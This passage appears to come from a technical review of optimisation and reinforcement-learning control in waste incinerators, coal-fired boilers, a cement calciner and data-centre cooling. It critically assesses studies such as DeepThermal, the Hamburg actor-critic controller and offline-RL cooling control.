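Huang, Meng and Qiao (2025) report much larger gains. They modelled NOₓ, sulphur dioxide, hydrogen chloride and steam flow separately, and also aimed to lower operating costs. On an industrial data set, the three pollutants fell by about 12% each, while steam flow rose by 4.45% and became steadier. The plant also needed 9.4% less urea and 20.4% less limestone slurry.

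The last figure is surprising because the slurry removes the acid gases. The sulphur and chlorine come from the waste, and changing the air does not remove them. This may be the same confusion of cause and effect as with coke in blast furnaces. Operators add slurry when acid gases rise, so a model could learn that less slurry means cleaner gas. A trial at the plant would show whether the saving is real.

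Steam output is an attractive objective because the plant sells the energy. *Development of a deep learning based framework*, from the University of Huddersfield, applied particle swarm optimization to a deep-learning surrogate and raised the predicted steam from 2.7 to 3.11 tonnes per tonne of waste, a gain of 15.2%. The surrogate's mean relative error was 7.79%, so part of the gain may come from settings where it overestimates steam output.

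### Linking the temperature setpoint to PID tuning

Most of these methods stop once they have chosen the settings. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Layer Optimization Control for Furnace Temperature Setting and Tracking*, also tune the controllers that have to reach them. In the first layer, a genetic algorithm chooses a furnace temperature between 900 and 950 °C that minimises

J = 0.0788·NOₓ + 0.9212·CO₂

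with both concentrations scaled by their recorded ranges. It selected 935 °C, at which the models predict 104 milligrams of NOₓ per cubic metre and 7.9% CO₂.

The large weight on CO₂ is hard to defend. Complete combustion turns nearly all the carbon in the waste into CO₂, whatever the temperature. The CO₂ concentration falls if extra air dilutes the gas or some carbon leaves as CO or stays in the ash. This objective therefore penalises the same CO₂ that the efficiency formula rewards, although both studies aim for cleaner incineration.

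The genetic algorithm is also more than the task requires. It rounds its candidates to whole degrees, which leaves 51 possible temperatures. It makes about 1,500 evaluations, from 30 candidates over 50 rounds, while checking every temperature once would take 51 and be certain to find the best.

The second layer is a better use of evolutionary search. Four PID loops hold the temperature by adjusting secondary air, feeder speed, drying-grate speed and ammonia injection. They interact, and their 12 constants are difficult to tune by hand. The search looks for the constants that minimise

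ITAE = Σ t·|e(t)|·Δt

where e is the temperature error and t is the time since the change. Errors that persist count more than brief ones at the start.

The layers share measurements. Every five minutes, the system compares predicted and measured pollutant levels and repeats the temperature search if the gap has changed enough. Retuning the PID loops takes longer than this search because each candidate tuning needs its own simulation, so the system retunes them only when the temperature model has drifted or the setpoint has moved by more than 1 °C.

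Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with models fitted to 16 hours of data from a relatively stable period at a Beijing plant in March 2021. After a step from 900 to 925 °C, the method's ITAE was 30, compared with 1,332 for an adaptive PID controller and 4,898 for a manually tuned one. The manual controller was a weak baseline, since its proportional constant was 0.1, while the optimised constants ranged from 0.9 to 2.5.

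The average error of the optimised controller was about 0.01 °C. The temperature in a real waste furnace fluctuates far more than that, so the simulation must leave out most of the disturbances that make it hard to control. High PID constants that work well in a simulation with so few disturbances could cause oscillation in a real furnace with delays.

The two layers can also work against each other. The second layer may adjust ammonia injection to correct the temperature, which also changes the NOₓ, but the first layer's NOₓ model accounts only for temperature.

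### Dioxins

Dioxins are a group of highly toxic chlorine compounds. Beijing's standard, China's national standard and European Union rules all limit them to 0.1 nanograms per cubic metre, with each compound weighted by its toxicity. Plants measure CO, NOₓ, sulphur dioxide and hydrogen chloride continuously, but measuring dioxins requires a gas sample and laboratory analysis. The Beijing standard requires at least one test a year, so an optimiser that changes the air settings every few minutes gets no useful feedback on dioxins.

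CO is only a partial indicator of dioxin emissions. High CO indicates poor combustion, in which dioxins and their precursors can survive. But dioxins can also form again after the furnace as the gas cools from 400 to 200 °C, catalysed by copper and iron compounds in the dust. Plants cool the gas quickly to limit this, and trap the remaining dioxins with activated carbon and a bag filter. Even when CO is very low, a plant can still emit dioxins if ash has built up in the boiler or the carbon supply has failed.

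Soft sensors for dioxins can use temperatures, gas concentrations and carbon dosing as inputs, but there are very few dioxin measurements to train them on. A furnace tested once a year produces ten laboratory results in a decade, while its other sensors record millions of readings. A flexible model can fit all ten results and still predict the next one wrongly.

In *Dioxin Emission Concentration Modeling Based on Simulation Mechanism*, Xia, Tang and colleagues combine knowledge from a simulation of the process with a linear regression decision tree, which divides the data into groups and fits a simple formula to each. Simulation can supply examples that the plant never measured, but any error in its chemistry carries over into the dioxin estimates.

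*Optimal Control of MSWI Processes* leaves dioxins to future work. Until soft sensors for dioxins are backed by more laboratory results, it is safer to keep the minimum temperature, gas residence time and CO limit as fixed constraints and use the dioxin estimate only as a warning. An optimiser that minimised the estimate could favour air settings where the estimate is too low, and the error could go undetected for months until the next laboratory test.

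## Waste incineration: what reinforcement learning has been used to control

After a search chooses the air settings, PI or PID controllers carry them out. Much of the research on reinforcement learning in incinerators concerns this lower level of control, where the learner adjusts a controller's gains (its constants K).

### Steam flow in two layers

*Intelligent Control of the Main Steam Flow Rate* (2025) aims to hold the steam flow from an incinerator's boiler at a target. The upper layer of its controller works much like the searches for air settings. A radial basis function network predicts steam flow from the grate speed and five settings: primary air, secondary air, pressure at the secondary air fan, pressure in the boiler drum, and feedwater flow. The developers fitted the network to 3,500 records from a grate furnace. On 750 other records, its error stayed within about 0.43, for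 a steam target of 79. A swarm search modelled on how antlions hunt then looks for values for the five settings at which the predicted steam flow equals the target, which took 243 rounds.

With five settings and one target, many combinations fit equally well, and the search does not favour those with low emissions. It returned a secondary air flow of 0.62 from a range of 0 to 11.4, although secondary air helps to burn off carbon monoxide. The feedwater setting is also doubtful. Boilers normally add water to replace the steam that leaves, so feedwater predicts steam well in the records, but pumping in more water does not make the fire hotter.

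In the lower layer, each setting has its own PI loop, which computes

u(k) = u(k−1) + K_I·e(k) + K_P·[e(k) − e(k−1)]

where e(k) is the setpoint minus the measured value at step k. An actor-critic learner chooses the gains K_P and K_I:

- State: the loop's error, the latest change in that error, and the grate speed, which stands in for the condition of the waste.
- Action: the two gains, with random noise added.
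- Reward: penalties for the squared steam error (weight 0.5), the loop's own error (0.6) and changes in the gains (0.1).

One small network outputs the gains and the critic's estimate V of long-run value. After each step, the critic's prediction error adjusts both parts of the network.

This reward penalizes every loop for the steam error. An air loop is penalized when its setpoint is wrong, even if it holds that setpoint perfectly, and no choice of gains can fix that. The gains would also keep changing at random however much the controller had learned. The spread of the noise is 1/(1 + exp(2V)), which shrinks as V rises, but every term in the reward is a penalty, so an accurate V never exceeds zero and the spread never falls below 0.5.

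When the grate speed changed, the upper layer chose new setpoints and the loops followed them. The study reports that the learned controller kept steam flow within the target range and performed better than both baselines, a conventional PI controller and a PID controller tuned by a recurrent neural network. However, the loops controlled a model of the incinerator, not a real plant. The study also reports that the system is highly sensitive to sensor noise, and it leaves the balance between steady steam and emissions to future work.

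### What gains can and cannot do

A policy that moves an air damper directly can close it at any moment. A policy that sets gains has less authority. When the error is zero and steady, the PI formula leaves the damper where it is, whatever the gains are. Any gains that keep the loop stable eventually bring the air to its setpoint, so the learner influences how the air gets there but not where it ends up. This limits the damage a bad policy can do. It also means that the learner cannot trade nitrogen oxides against carbon monoxide, because the setpoints determine that balance. (A policy that adds its own correction to a PID controller's output has more freedom.)

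Bad gains can still destabilise a loop. Suppose that a loop uses only K_I, that a change in its output takes two steps to reach the measurement, and that one unit of output changes the measurement by G. The error then follows

e(k+1) = e(k) − G·K_I·e(k−1)

and dies out only if G·K_I is between 0 and 1. After a setpoint change of 10 units, a value of 0.3 gives errors of 10, 10, 7, 4, 1.9 and 0.7. A value of 1.2 gives 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and the swings grow until the damper reaches its end stops. If the delay is three steps, the upper limit drops to about 0.62.

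Both G and the delay depend on the equipment and the fire, so gains that worked in the morning may be too high by the afternoon. A learner that keeps changing the gains can also make a loop unstable by switching between two sets at the wrong moments, even if the loop is stable with either set alone. The penalty on gain changes in the steam study discourages such switching but does not rule it out.

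### Furnace temperature

In *Furnace Temperature Control Using IT2FBLS-based Reinforcement Learning PID for MSWI Process*, Tian, Tang and colleagues (2025) use an actor-critic method to tune all three gains of a PID controller. They wanted to imitate experts who frequently adjust the furnace by hand. The actor and critic share a fuzzy network, which represents a statement such as "the error is large" as true to some degree. The network is interval type-II, which means it uses a range instead of a single degree, to allow for uncertain measurements and changing waste.

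The tests were simulations based on plant data. The table compares the absolute temperature error of three of the controllers. The figures are evidently averages in degrees, since single deviations after a setpoint change reached about 10.

| Controller | Constant setpoint | Changing setpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PID tuned by reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 0.315 |
| Adaptive PID without reinforcement learning | 0.204 | 0.460 |
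| PID with fixed gains | 0.343 | 0.511 |

At a constant setpoint, the ordinary adaptive controller achieves nearly all the improvement over fixed gains that reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the setpoint changes, with an error 32% lower than the adaptive controller's. But even fixed gains kept the simulated furnace within about half a degree of the setpoint on average, whereas the temperature at the plant ranged from 880 to 988 °C in one day. The simulated furnace is therefore as unrealistically steady as the one in the genetic-algorithm study of the same task.

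Tian and colleagues also use Lyapunov's method to prove that the learning converges and the control loop is stable. Such a proof shows that some quantity, often the squared error, shrinks as the controller runs. *A Review of Neural Network Control in Municipal Solid Waste Incineration Processes* (Tang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists nine neural-network controllers with stability proofs of this kind and four whose stability is supported only by simulation.

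Many of these proofs require the learning rate η to stay below a limit such as 2/g², where g is the slope of the plant's output with respect to the network's weights. For a single weight and an output error e, one learning step changes the weight by η·e·g and the output by about η·e·g², which leaves an error of about e·(1 − η·g²). With η = 0.4 and g = 2, the factor in brackets is −0.6, so the error shrinks. If different waste doubles the slope to 4, the factor becomes −5.4 and the error grows more than fivefold in one step. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the designers know how strongly the furnace can respond.

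### Ammonia and sludge in a cement calciner

Balancing emissions against cost requires a policy that chooses the plant's settings. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Research on Deep Reinforcement Learning Multi-objective Optimization Control of SNCR Denitration System*, used DDPG to train one for a cement calciner that also burns sludge. A calciner heats powdered limestone before it enters the kiln. As in an incinerator, operators inject ammonia into the hot gas to remove nitrogen oxides. Burning sludge also releases some ammonia, which can remove some of the nitrogen oxides.

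The policy chose the ammonia flow and the amount of sludge to try to lower both the nitrogen oxide concentration and the cost of removing the oxides. It learned from a surrogate model made of many small decision trees. The model's nitrogen oxide predictions were off by 3.48% on average. At 427.87 litres of ammonia an hour and 9.78 tonnes of sludge an hour, the predicted concentration was 225.99 milligrams per cubic metre and the treatment cost 1,747.8 yuan an hour.

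Liu and Wu report that, in simulation, both figures were lower than under normal operation or with the other optimisation methods they tried, and that the nitrogen oxide concentration fluctuated less. The surrogate's average error is about 8 milligrams at this concentration, so a smaller advantage over another method would mean little. Unlike a Pareto front, a single operating point also does not show how much reducing one figure further would raise the other.

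### An incinerator anyone can download

Most of these simulators depend on records from one plant, which makes the results hard for other researchers to check. *CiRL* (Zocco, Corti and Malvezzi, 2025) presents an open-source set of simulated tasks related to recycling and carbon removal, including an incinerator. Six differential equations describe the masses of waste, char and gas, and the temperatures of the waste bed and the gas above it. The reward is minus the squared difference between the gas temperature and its target, so the task has only one objective.

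In the simulation, the action is the heat exchanged between the gas space and its surroundings, and it enters the temperature equation directly. Operators can only change this heat indirectly, by adjusting the air, the feed or the grate, and it responds after a delay. The simulated task should therefore be easier than the real one.

Zocco and colleagues trained five algorithms on it for 200,000 steps, with one run each. Four of them, including DDPG and PPO, ended with a lower average reward than they had at the start. The exception was augmented random search, which tries random changes to a policy's weights and has no critic. Its reward rose from −365,000 to −353,000, but it still finished behind DDPG (−344,000) and SAC, an actor-critic method (−341,000). The five starting rewards ranged from −323,000 to −365,000, a larger difference than the change in any algorithm's reward during training.

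In effect, none of the algorithms learned the task, and one run of each is not enough to rank them. The failure may be due to a setup problem, such as badly scaled rewards or an action range too small to move the temperature. Since the code is public, other researchers can test these explanations and add air settings and emissions to the model.

### From a simulated plant to a real one

Schlappa, Hegemann and Spinler (2024), in *Optimizing Control of Waste Incineration Plants Using Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twins*, sought to improve the steam output and emissions of a German incinerator. They fitted a neural network to the plant's data to serve as a digital twin, then trained a deep Q-network on it. They report that the learned policy outperformed the human operator.

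They expected the gain to come partly from more frequent and varied interventions, because operators tend to use only a few controls and adjust them rarely. The plant's records therefore contain few examples of such interventions, so part of the apparent gain could be prediction error, as with the steelmaking records.

A project at the University of Bremen with the energy company Uniper aimed to use such a controller on a real incinerator. The university's *Reinforcement Learning for controlling waste incineration plants* describes a plan to build a model from differential equations and neural networks, and then train a neural-network controller on it by trial and error. The cost function would weight steady steam, high waste throughput and low emissions.

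A thesis proposal from the project, the University of Bremen's *Application of off-policy reinforcement learning algorithms*, rules out learning directly on a power plant. A controller trained on a model is also expected to fit the plant imperfectly, because the fuel is too uneven to describe exactly, so the proposal suggests offline reinforcement learning from historical plant data as a fallback. The university's *Projects* page still lists the work as current, but the project's description contains no results from a plant, so closed-loop control has not been documented.

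In the University of Bremen project *Optimized control of waste incineration plants*, AI predicts the heating value and emissions of each batch of waste from camera images, and a conventional controller uses these predictions to control the firing. The project has access to a working plant in the port of Bremen.

An actor-critic controller had run on a real incinerator in Hamburg two decades earlier. *Application of Action Dependent Heuristic Dynamic Programming* (Stephan, Wintrich and colleagues, 2004) describes the controller, which was meant to prevent surges of carbon monoxide when barrels of hazardous waste entered a rotary kiln. Staff could not open the barrels to check their contents. If a barrel held more energy than its label indicated, the fire ran short of oxygen, and the plant had often broken its emission limit by the time the gas sensors responded.

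The controller used the kiln temperature and a compressed record of the flame over about eight minutes, taken from a camera. It changed only the setpoint of a PID controller for oxygen. The reward was 1 minus the scaled carbon monoxide concentration, while a separate PID controller held the kiln temperature by adjusting the other fuels. The operators would not accept a long period of poor control, so training took place on records:

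1. The critic learned to predict the value of the operators' recorded actions.
2. The actor learned to copy those actions.
3. The critic's slope then showed how to change the actor's output to raise the predicted value.

In one example from online operation, the critic's estimate dropped at 12:40, three minutes before carbon monoxide began to rise, and the controller immediately raised the oxygen setpoint. Carbon monoxide still peaked, but Stephan and colleagues write that such peaks are usually up to ten times larger. They acknowledged that a fuller comparison with conventional operation was still to come. Because the contents of the barrel were unknown, nobody knows how large this peak would have been without the extra air.

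### How many objectives, and how many plants

| Work | Plant goals | Where the controller ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stephan and colleagues | Carbon monoxide | Closed loop on a plant |
| Schlappa and colleagues | Steam and emissions | Digital twin |
| Liu and Wu | Nitrogen oxides and treatment cost | Simulation |
| *Intelligent Control of the Main Steam Flow Rate* | Steam flow | Simulation |
| Tian and colleagues | Furnace temperature | Simulation |
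| Zocco and colleagues | Gas temperature | Simulation |
| University of Bremen | Steam, throughput and emissions | No reported plant trial |

Three of these seven efforts combine reinforcement learning with several plant goals. One of them concerns a cement works and another has reported no plant results, so the study by Schlappa and colleagues is the only completed one on an incinerator. The steam study is not among the three because two of the three terms in its reward concern the behaviour of the control loop. Of the seven, only the Hamburg controller ran in closed loop on a plant, and it learned a single objective.

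One likely reason for the gap is that training for several goals requires a simulator that predicts the results for all of them well, including emissions that depend on unmeasured properties of the waste. The Hamburg developers avoided needing such a simulator by training on records of one gas and leaving the temperature to a PID controller.

Companies may have gone further without publishing the details. In June 2026 the Chinese state-owned group CECEP announced that an AI combustion system was on the market (*CNEPG Develops AI Combustion System for Waste Incineration*). It also said that most incinerators still rely on operators' experience and a conventional distributed control system (DCS). CECEP attributes the product's benefits to "advanced intelligent control technologies", which could mean a trained policy or just a neural network that predicts steam flow.

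## Coal-fired boilers: learning from years of operating records

The hazardous-waste controller in Hamburg learned from plant records, and power stations have far more of them. A large coal-fired unit stores readings from hundreds of sensors, along with the operators' settings. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to search for a better policy without testing any actions on the boiler.

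DDPG also learns from stored transitions, but it keeps adding new ones as its latest policy acts. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the offline setting, in which the learner gets one fixed dataset produced by somebody else's decisions and acts only after training. This suits a boiler well because the data already exist and engineers don't need a detailed physical simulator, which is very hard to build when parts of the furnace are too hot for sensors. However, the records are incomplete, which makes learning from them difficult.

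### Why missing actions look good

In the Q-learning table at the Raahe steelworks, actions that no operator had tried kept their initial values. A neural network extrapolates instead, so it overestimates the values of some untried actions and underestimates others. The maximum in the Q-learning update selects the overestimates. Actor-critic methods have the same problem, because the actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highest.

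Suppose that every air setting in some state is really worth −50. The critic is right about the three settings that operators use, but its estimates for ten others range from −58 to −42. The target then uses −42, which is 8 too high, and the estimated value of the preceding state rises too. If the maximum adds an error δ at every step, the total error B satisfies

B = γ·(δ + B), so B = γδ/(1 − γ)

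With γ = 0.99 this is 99δ, and an error of 8 per step could grow to almost 800.

An offline learner can't try the overrated setting, see the poor result and lower its estimate, as a learner with access to the process would. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an actor-critic method learned from fixed data on a simulated running robot. Its performance improved, then fell sharply during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the decline, so this is not ordinary overfitting. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, proposes computing the targets from actions for which the critic's value estimates are less uncertain.

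Variety in the data matters more than volume, because years of records from the same operating habits add little new information. If the recorded actions were uniformly random, standard actor-critic methods could do very well, since no action would be missing. Plant records are close to the opposite. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a study of data centres, notes that records from routine, rule-based operation lack diversity and cover few combinations of states and actions.

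The usual remedy is to keep the policy π close to the behaviour policy π_β, the one that produced the data:

maximise Q(s, π(s)) subject to D(π, π_β) ≤ ε

where D measures how much the two policies differ. This reduces the errors but limits the possible gain. It also matters how designers measure the difference. If operators chose a good setting only 5% of the time, a rule that makes the policy match their frequencies will hold it back. A rule that only forbids settings they never used lets the policy choose the good one every time.

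### DeepThermal's records and simulator

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied offline reinforcement learning to coal-fired boilers in Chinese power stations. In these boilers, mills grind the coal to powder, and air blows it into the furnace at 20 to 48 points. Operators adjust the air valves at these points to form a large fireball in the centre. The heat turns water into steam for the turbine. A unit has 70 to 100 major control variables, including those for the mills, fans and cooling water.

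Most modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90 to 94%, so there is little left to gain in percentage terms. But these units burn a lot of fuel, and Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% increase in efficiency would save a 600-megawatt unit over 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

The data covered one to two years of operation for each unit. Older records were left out because equipment changes and wears. Merging sensors and controls that do similar things left about 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. At one record every 20 to 30 seconds, the data came to 1 to 2 million records.

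From these data they trained a simulator. It is a recurrent neural network built from long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry information from one time step to the next. Its structure follows the path of the energy:

1. One block predicts the state of the mills from the mill settings, the coal's chemical properties and the outside temperature.
2. The next block takes the first block's internal state, adds the furnace readings and air settings, and predicts the burning stage.
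3. The last block takes the burning block's internal state and predicts the steam stage.

In the network, an air setting affects the predicted steam only through its effect on the fire, as in the boiler. During training, the network's own predictions gradually replaced more of the measurements it received as inputs. Without this, a network that is accurate one step ahead can drift badly over many steps. Adding noise to the inputs early in training also made the network more robust.

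The paper reports a root-mean-square error of 0.00065 for this simulator and 0.0017 for a standard LSTM network. But the mean absolute errors it lists for the same models are larger (0.0016 and 0.025), and a root-mean-square error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error. The reported root-mean-square figures are probably mean squared errors. If so, the simulator's root-mean-square error is about 38% lower than the standard network's, rather than 61%.

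### Efficiency, nitrogen oxides and safety costs

The reward is a weighted sum:

r = 0.8·(combustion efficiency) + 0.2·(reduction in nitrogen oxides)

Zhan and colleagues chose 0.8 because efficiency is the main concern for many power plants. The policy's trade-off between efficiency and nitrogen oxide also depends on how the designers scaled the two terms.

Safety requirements enter separately. The policy incurs a cost when the unit misses its electrical load or when furnace pressure or temperatures leave their permitted ranges. Experts set weights that combine these costs into one number, and a Lagrange multiplier λ raises or lowers their influence during training. The policy learns to maximise

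min(Q₁, Q₂) − λ·(Q_c − l)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are two separately trained reward critics, Q_c is a critic for the safety costs, and l is the permitted total. Using the lower of two reward estimates makes overrating less likely, because both critics would have to overrate the same action. The same trick would be dangerous for the costs, where the lower estimate is the optimistic one, so there is only one cost critic.

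Like other limits on an expected total, the limit l allows brief violations. It also covers all the costs together, so the policy can offset poor pressure control with good temperature control.

### Deciding which simulated steps to trust

The simulator lets the learner try settings that operators rarely used, but the simulator is least reliable for those settings because it was trained on the same narrow records. DeepThermal's algorithm, MORE (model-based offline reinforcement learning with restrictive exploration), therefore checks every simulated step in two ways.

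1. It starts from a real record, lets the current policy choose an action, and asks the simulator for the next state, reward and costs.
2. It adds small random noise to the state and action several times and measures how much the predictions vary. If the variance exceeds a threshold, it discards the step.
3. A second neural network, a variational autoencoder, estimates how common this combination of state and action is in the records. The result is a score p, which approximates the logarithm of the data density.
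4. If p is below a threshold l_p, the algorithm keeps the step but lowers its reward.
5. The actor and critics train on a mixture of real records and the remaining simulated steps.

The formula for the reduced reward is

r′ = r / (1 + max(0, κ·(l_p − p)))

where κ sets the severity. Zhan and colleagues used κ = 5 in tests on standard simulated tasks. With that value, an invented threshold of −2.0 and a predicted reward of 0.90, the results are:

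| Score p | Divisor | Reward used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| −2.02 | 1.1 | 0.82 |
| −2.20 | 2.0 | 0.45 |

If a familiar setting earns 0.80, the learner will choose the slightly unusual setting at 0.82 over it, but not the stranger one at 0.45. It can therefore go a little beyond what operators did. The formula requires positive rewards, which DeepThermal uses, because dividing a reward of −0.90 by 2 would raise it to −0.45 and make an unfamiliar step look better.

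The checks cannot catch every error. A simulator that always predicted the same result would pass the first check because noise would not affect its predictions. The second check does not help where records are plentiful but misleading, as when operators add coke to a blast furnace because it is getting cold. The formula lowers only the reward, so if the simulator underestimated the safety cost of an unfamiliar step, training would use that estimate unchanged.

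Benchmark results suggest that the selective approach helps most when the data lack variety. MORE scored best on two of six datasets from simulated walking and running robots, and second on three. MOPO, an earlier method that penalises simulated steps according to how uncertain its model is, scored slightly higher than MORE on two of the three varied datasets. But MORE scored much higher on all three datasets that came from a single, half-trained policy, which resemble plant records more closely.

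### Six tests of about an hour

Zhan and colleagues compared conditions before and after operators began to follow the policy's recommendations, in tests that mostly lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. At the Nanning power station, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at three loads within about 60 minutes. These are presumably percentage points, because the starting and final values reported for a second station, Langfang, show that its increases are given that way.

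| Station | Load in megawatts | Largest rise in efficiency | Other changes reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 | Nitrogen oxides fairly stable |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 | Nitrogen oxides fairly stable |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 | Nitrogen oxides fairly stable |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 (93.34% to 93.99%) | Nitrogen oxides down from 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre; exhaust gas 8.6 °C cooler |
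| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 | Exhaust gas 9.8 °C cooler |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 (93% to 93.51%) | Carbon in the fly ash down from 0.56% to 0.38% |

These are the largest increases during each test, not averages, and the highest of many readings will usually be above the first even if nothing has changed. If efficiency fluctuated at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the mean. The cooler exhaust gas suggests that random variation was not the only cause, at least at Langfang. By a common rule of thumb, cooling the exhaust by 20 °C raises boiler efficiency by about one percentage point, so a fall of 9.8 °C would explain most of the gain at 250 megawatts.

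A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether the policy's recommended settings cooled the exhaust. Cleaner heat-exchange surfaces can also cool it, and boilers blow soot off these surfaces from time to time. A change in the coal could also have raised efficiency. The operators knew a test was under way and may have watched the fire more closely than usual. If engineers tended to begin tests when efficiency was low, some recovery was likely even without the new settings.

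All six tests of DeepThermal point the same way, which counts in its favour. Zhan and colleagues also cite falls in unburned carbon, flue-gas oxygen and exhaust temperature at Nanning as clear evidence of better combustion. But engineers often calculate boiler efficiency from these same quantities, and if so, the falls don't independently confirm the efficiency result. A stronger test would switch at random between following and ignoring the recommendations over several weeks of similar loads. It would also show slower effects, such as the furnace-wall corrosion that burning with less oxygen can cause, which an hour is far too short to reveal.

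### What deployment in four plants means

DeepThermal ran in advisory mode at four power stations: Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Huadian Xinzhou Guangyu. The screen shows the current value of each control variable with the recommended value below it, in red if the two differ greatly and in yellow if they differ moderately. Operators then decide what to change in the distributed control system (DCS). They can also enter information that no sensor provides, such as the coal's chemical properties.

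The tested system therefore differed from the trained policy. In training, the policy could change 30 to 50 settings every 20 to 30 seconds. No operator can enter values that quickly, so the operators applied only some of the recommendations, more slowly and using their own judgement. They may have ignored bad advice or applied good advice too late. The efficiency gains and safe operation do not show how the boiler would behave if the policy wrote its outputs directly to the DCS.

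*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists DeepThermal among real-world deployments and describes it as "successfully deployed in four large coal-fired thermal power plants". That is true, but the plants accepted it as an advisory tool, so these deployments don't show that a learned policy has controlled a boiler on its own.

Advisory mode does help offline learning in one way, by letting later training correct estimates that were too optimistic. Zhan and colleagues designed the system so that engineers can retrain it every few months on new records, which include the real results of any unusual recommendations that operators tried.

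### Later work on coal-fired plants

The same need to stay close to past operation arises without reinforcement learning. Ashraf, Dua and Debnath (2025), in *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants*, fitted a surrogate model to 1,278 hourly averages from a 660-megawatt unit and searched it for settings with high thermal efficiency. Without further restrictions, the search returned combinations that the plant's control system could not use, in which steam pressure and air flow did not rise and fall together as they normally do.

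They then required such pairs of variables to satisfy

|x₁ − x₂| < τ

where both are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and plant experts choose τ. With τ = 0.15, for example, steam pressure at 0.8 of its range requires air flow between 0.65 and 0.95. At values of τ up to 0.15, the solutions resembled past operation.

In a plant test where operators held conditions near the recommended values, Ashraf and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of 0.64 percentage points, based on ten-minute averages. The baseline for this gain is unclear. In their two examples, measured efficiency was 42.43% against the model's predicted optimum of 40.82%, and 41.55% against 41.61%. If the average is calculated in the same way, it measures the model's prediction error rather than any improvement at the plant.

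*A Data-driven Multi-Step Temporal Difference Pretraining Framework of Deep Q-Network* (Pu, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) presents a boiler agent pretrained on historical data. The agent is much simpler than DeepThermal. It observes oxygen, steam flow, drum pressure and the steam target, and every 20 seconds it chooses among five adjustments to the coal feeder and the air blower. The reward depends on steam flow, oxygen and drum pressure.

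The study's main idea is to change the training target. The usual target contains one recorded reward and then relies on the critic. Pu and colleagues used n recorded rewards first:

y = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·Q(sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 3, the target includes a minute of real data, which gives the boiler some time to respond, and it depends less on the critic's estimate, which may be inflated. The agent with n = 1 often made plain mistakes, such as cutting the coal when steam was already short. Three steps worked best, and five did worse. A disadvantage of a large n is that the recorded rewards reflect what the operators did next, not what the new policy would have done.

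Pu and colleagues give a figure of 83.4% for the three-step agent, but they describe it as agreement with expert actions in the abstract and as the share of reasonable actions in the body of the paper. These measures differ because an action can be reasonable without matching the expert's. Pu and colleagues also calculate that the agent would use 5.8% less energy than manual operation.

That saving is doubtful because Pu and colleagues tested the agent on recorded states. If the agent reduces the coal feed, the steam flow in the next record does not fall, because it still reflects the coal that the operators fed. The agent can therefore appear to save fuel without showing that it could maintain the steam supply. The paper also mentions an evaluation in a simulated environment, but it leaves real-time deployment to future work.

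Coal-fired plants have used closed-loop reinforcement learning for a narrower decision, when to start and stop coal mills. The Chinese study *基于深度强化学习的火电机组制粉系统自启停智能决策* describes a system that decides this based on the grid's planned load. After simulation tests, its developers applied the system to the regularly used mills of a 1,000-megawatt unit. They report significant energy savings, though the abstract gives no figure. AlphaGalileo's *Intelligent Technologies Reshape Operational Flexibility of Coal-Fired Power Plants*, a summary of a review, says that integrated platforms in coal power as a whole are only "gradually realizing" closed-loop, data-driven operation.

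### From advice to direct control in a data centre

The strongest evidence for offline reinforcement learning from this line of work comes from data-centre cooling. Xianyuan Zhan, who led DeepThermal, later worked with another team on two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the policy sent commands directly to the cooling units every five minutes.

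Each room has 10 or 11 units that blow air over pipes of cold water. The policy sets the fan speed f and the water valve opening o of each. Its reward is

r = r₀ − β₁·Σf³ − β₂·Σln(1 + exp(T − T_max)) − β₃·Σo − β₄·Σln(1 + exp(L − L_max))

where T is the air temperature at each sensor in front of the servers, L is the temperature of the air leaving each unit, and the β are weights. Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so running a fan 10% slower saves about 27% of its power. The logarithmic terms are close to zero well below the temperature limit, 0.69 at the limit and about 3 at three degrees above it. They start to rise before the limit, which encourages the policy to keep a margin.

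The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, with about 180,000 and 140,000 samples, far fewer than DeepThermal had. They were also narrow, because PID controllers had run the units with few changes of setpoint. The developers used no simulator. Instead, the policy maximises

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − (inconsistency between forward and backward predictions)

The middle term keeps the learner's action close to the recorded action a. The last term uses two networks, one that predicts how the room will change over the next step and one that predicts the change in reverse. If their predictions for an action are inconsistent, the learner treats that action as less reliable. This provides some basis for evaluating actions missing from the records.

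The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. The other units stayed under PID control. To avoid abrupt changes, the system applied the average of the policy's last five outputs. In over 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, the energy used by the cooling units relative to the servers fell by 14 to 21%, and Zhan, Zhu and colleagues observed no violations of the safety or operating limits.

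The comparison is better than DeepThermal's but still not ideal. In one room, the policy ran four units for 14 days in June 2024, and PID controllers ran them for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. The savings of 20% and 21% with the policy controlling all units come from comparing autumn days with PID operation in May. A direct before-and-after check in autumn also showed a clear improvement, while the temperature of the incoming water changed little.

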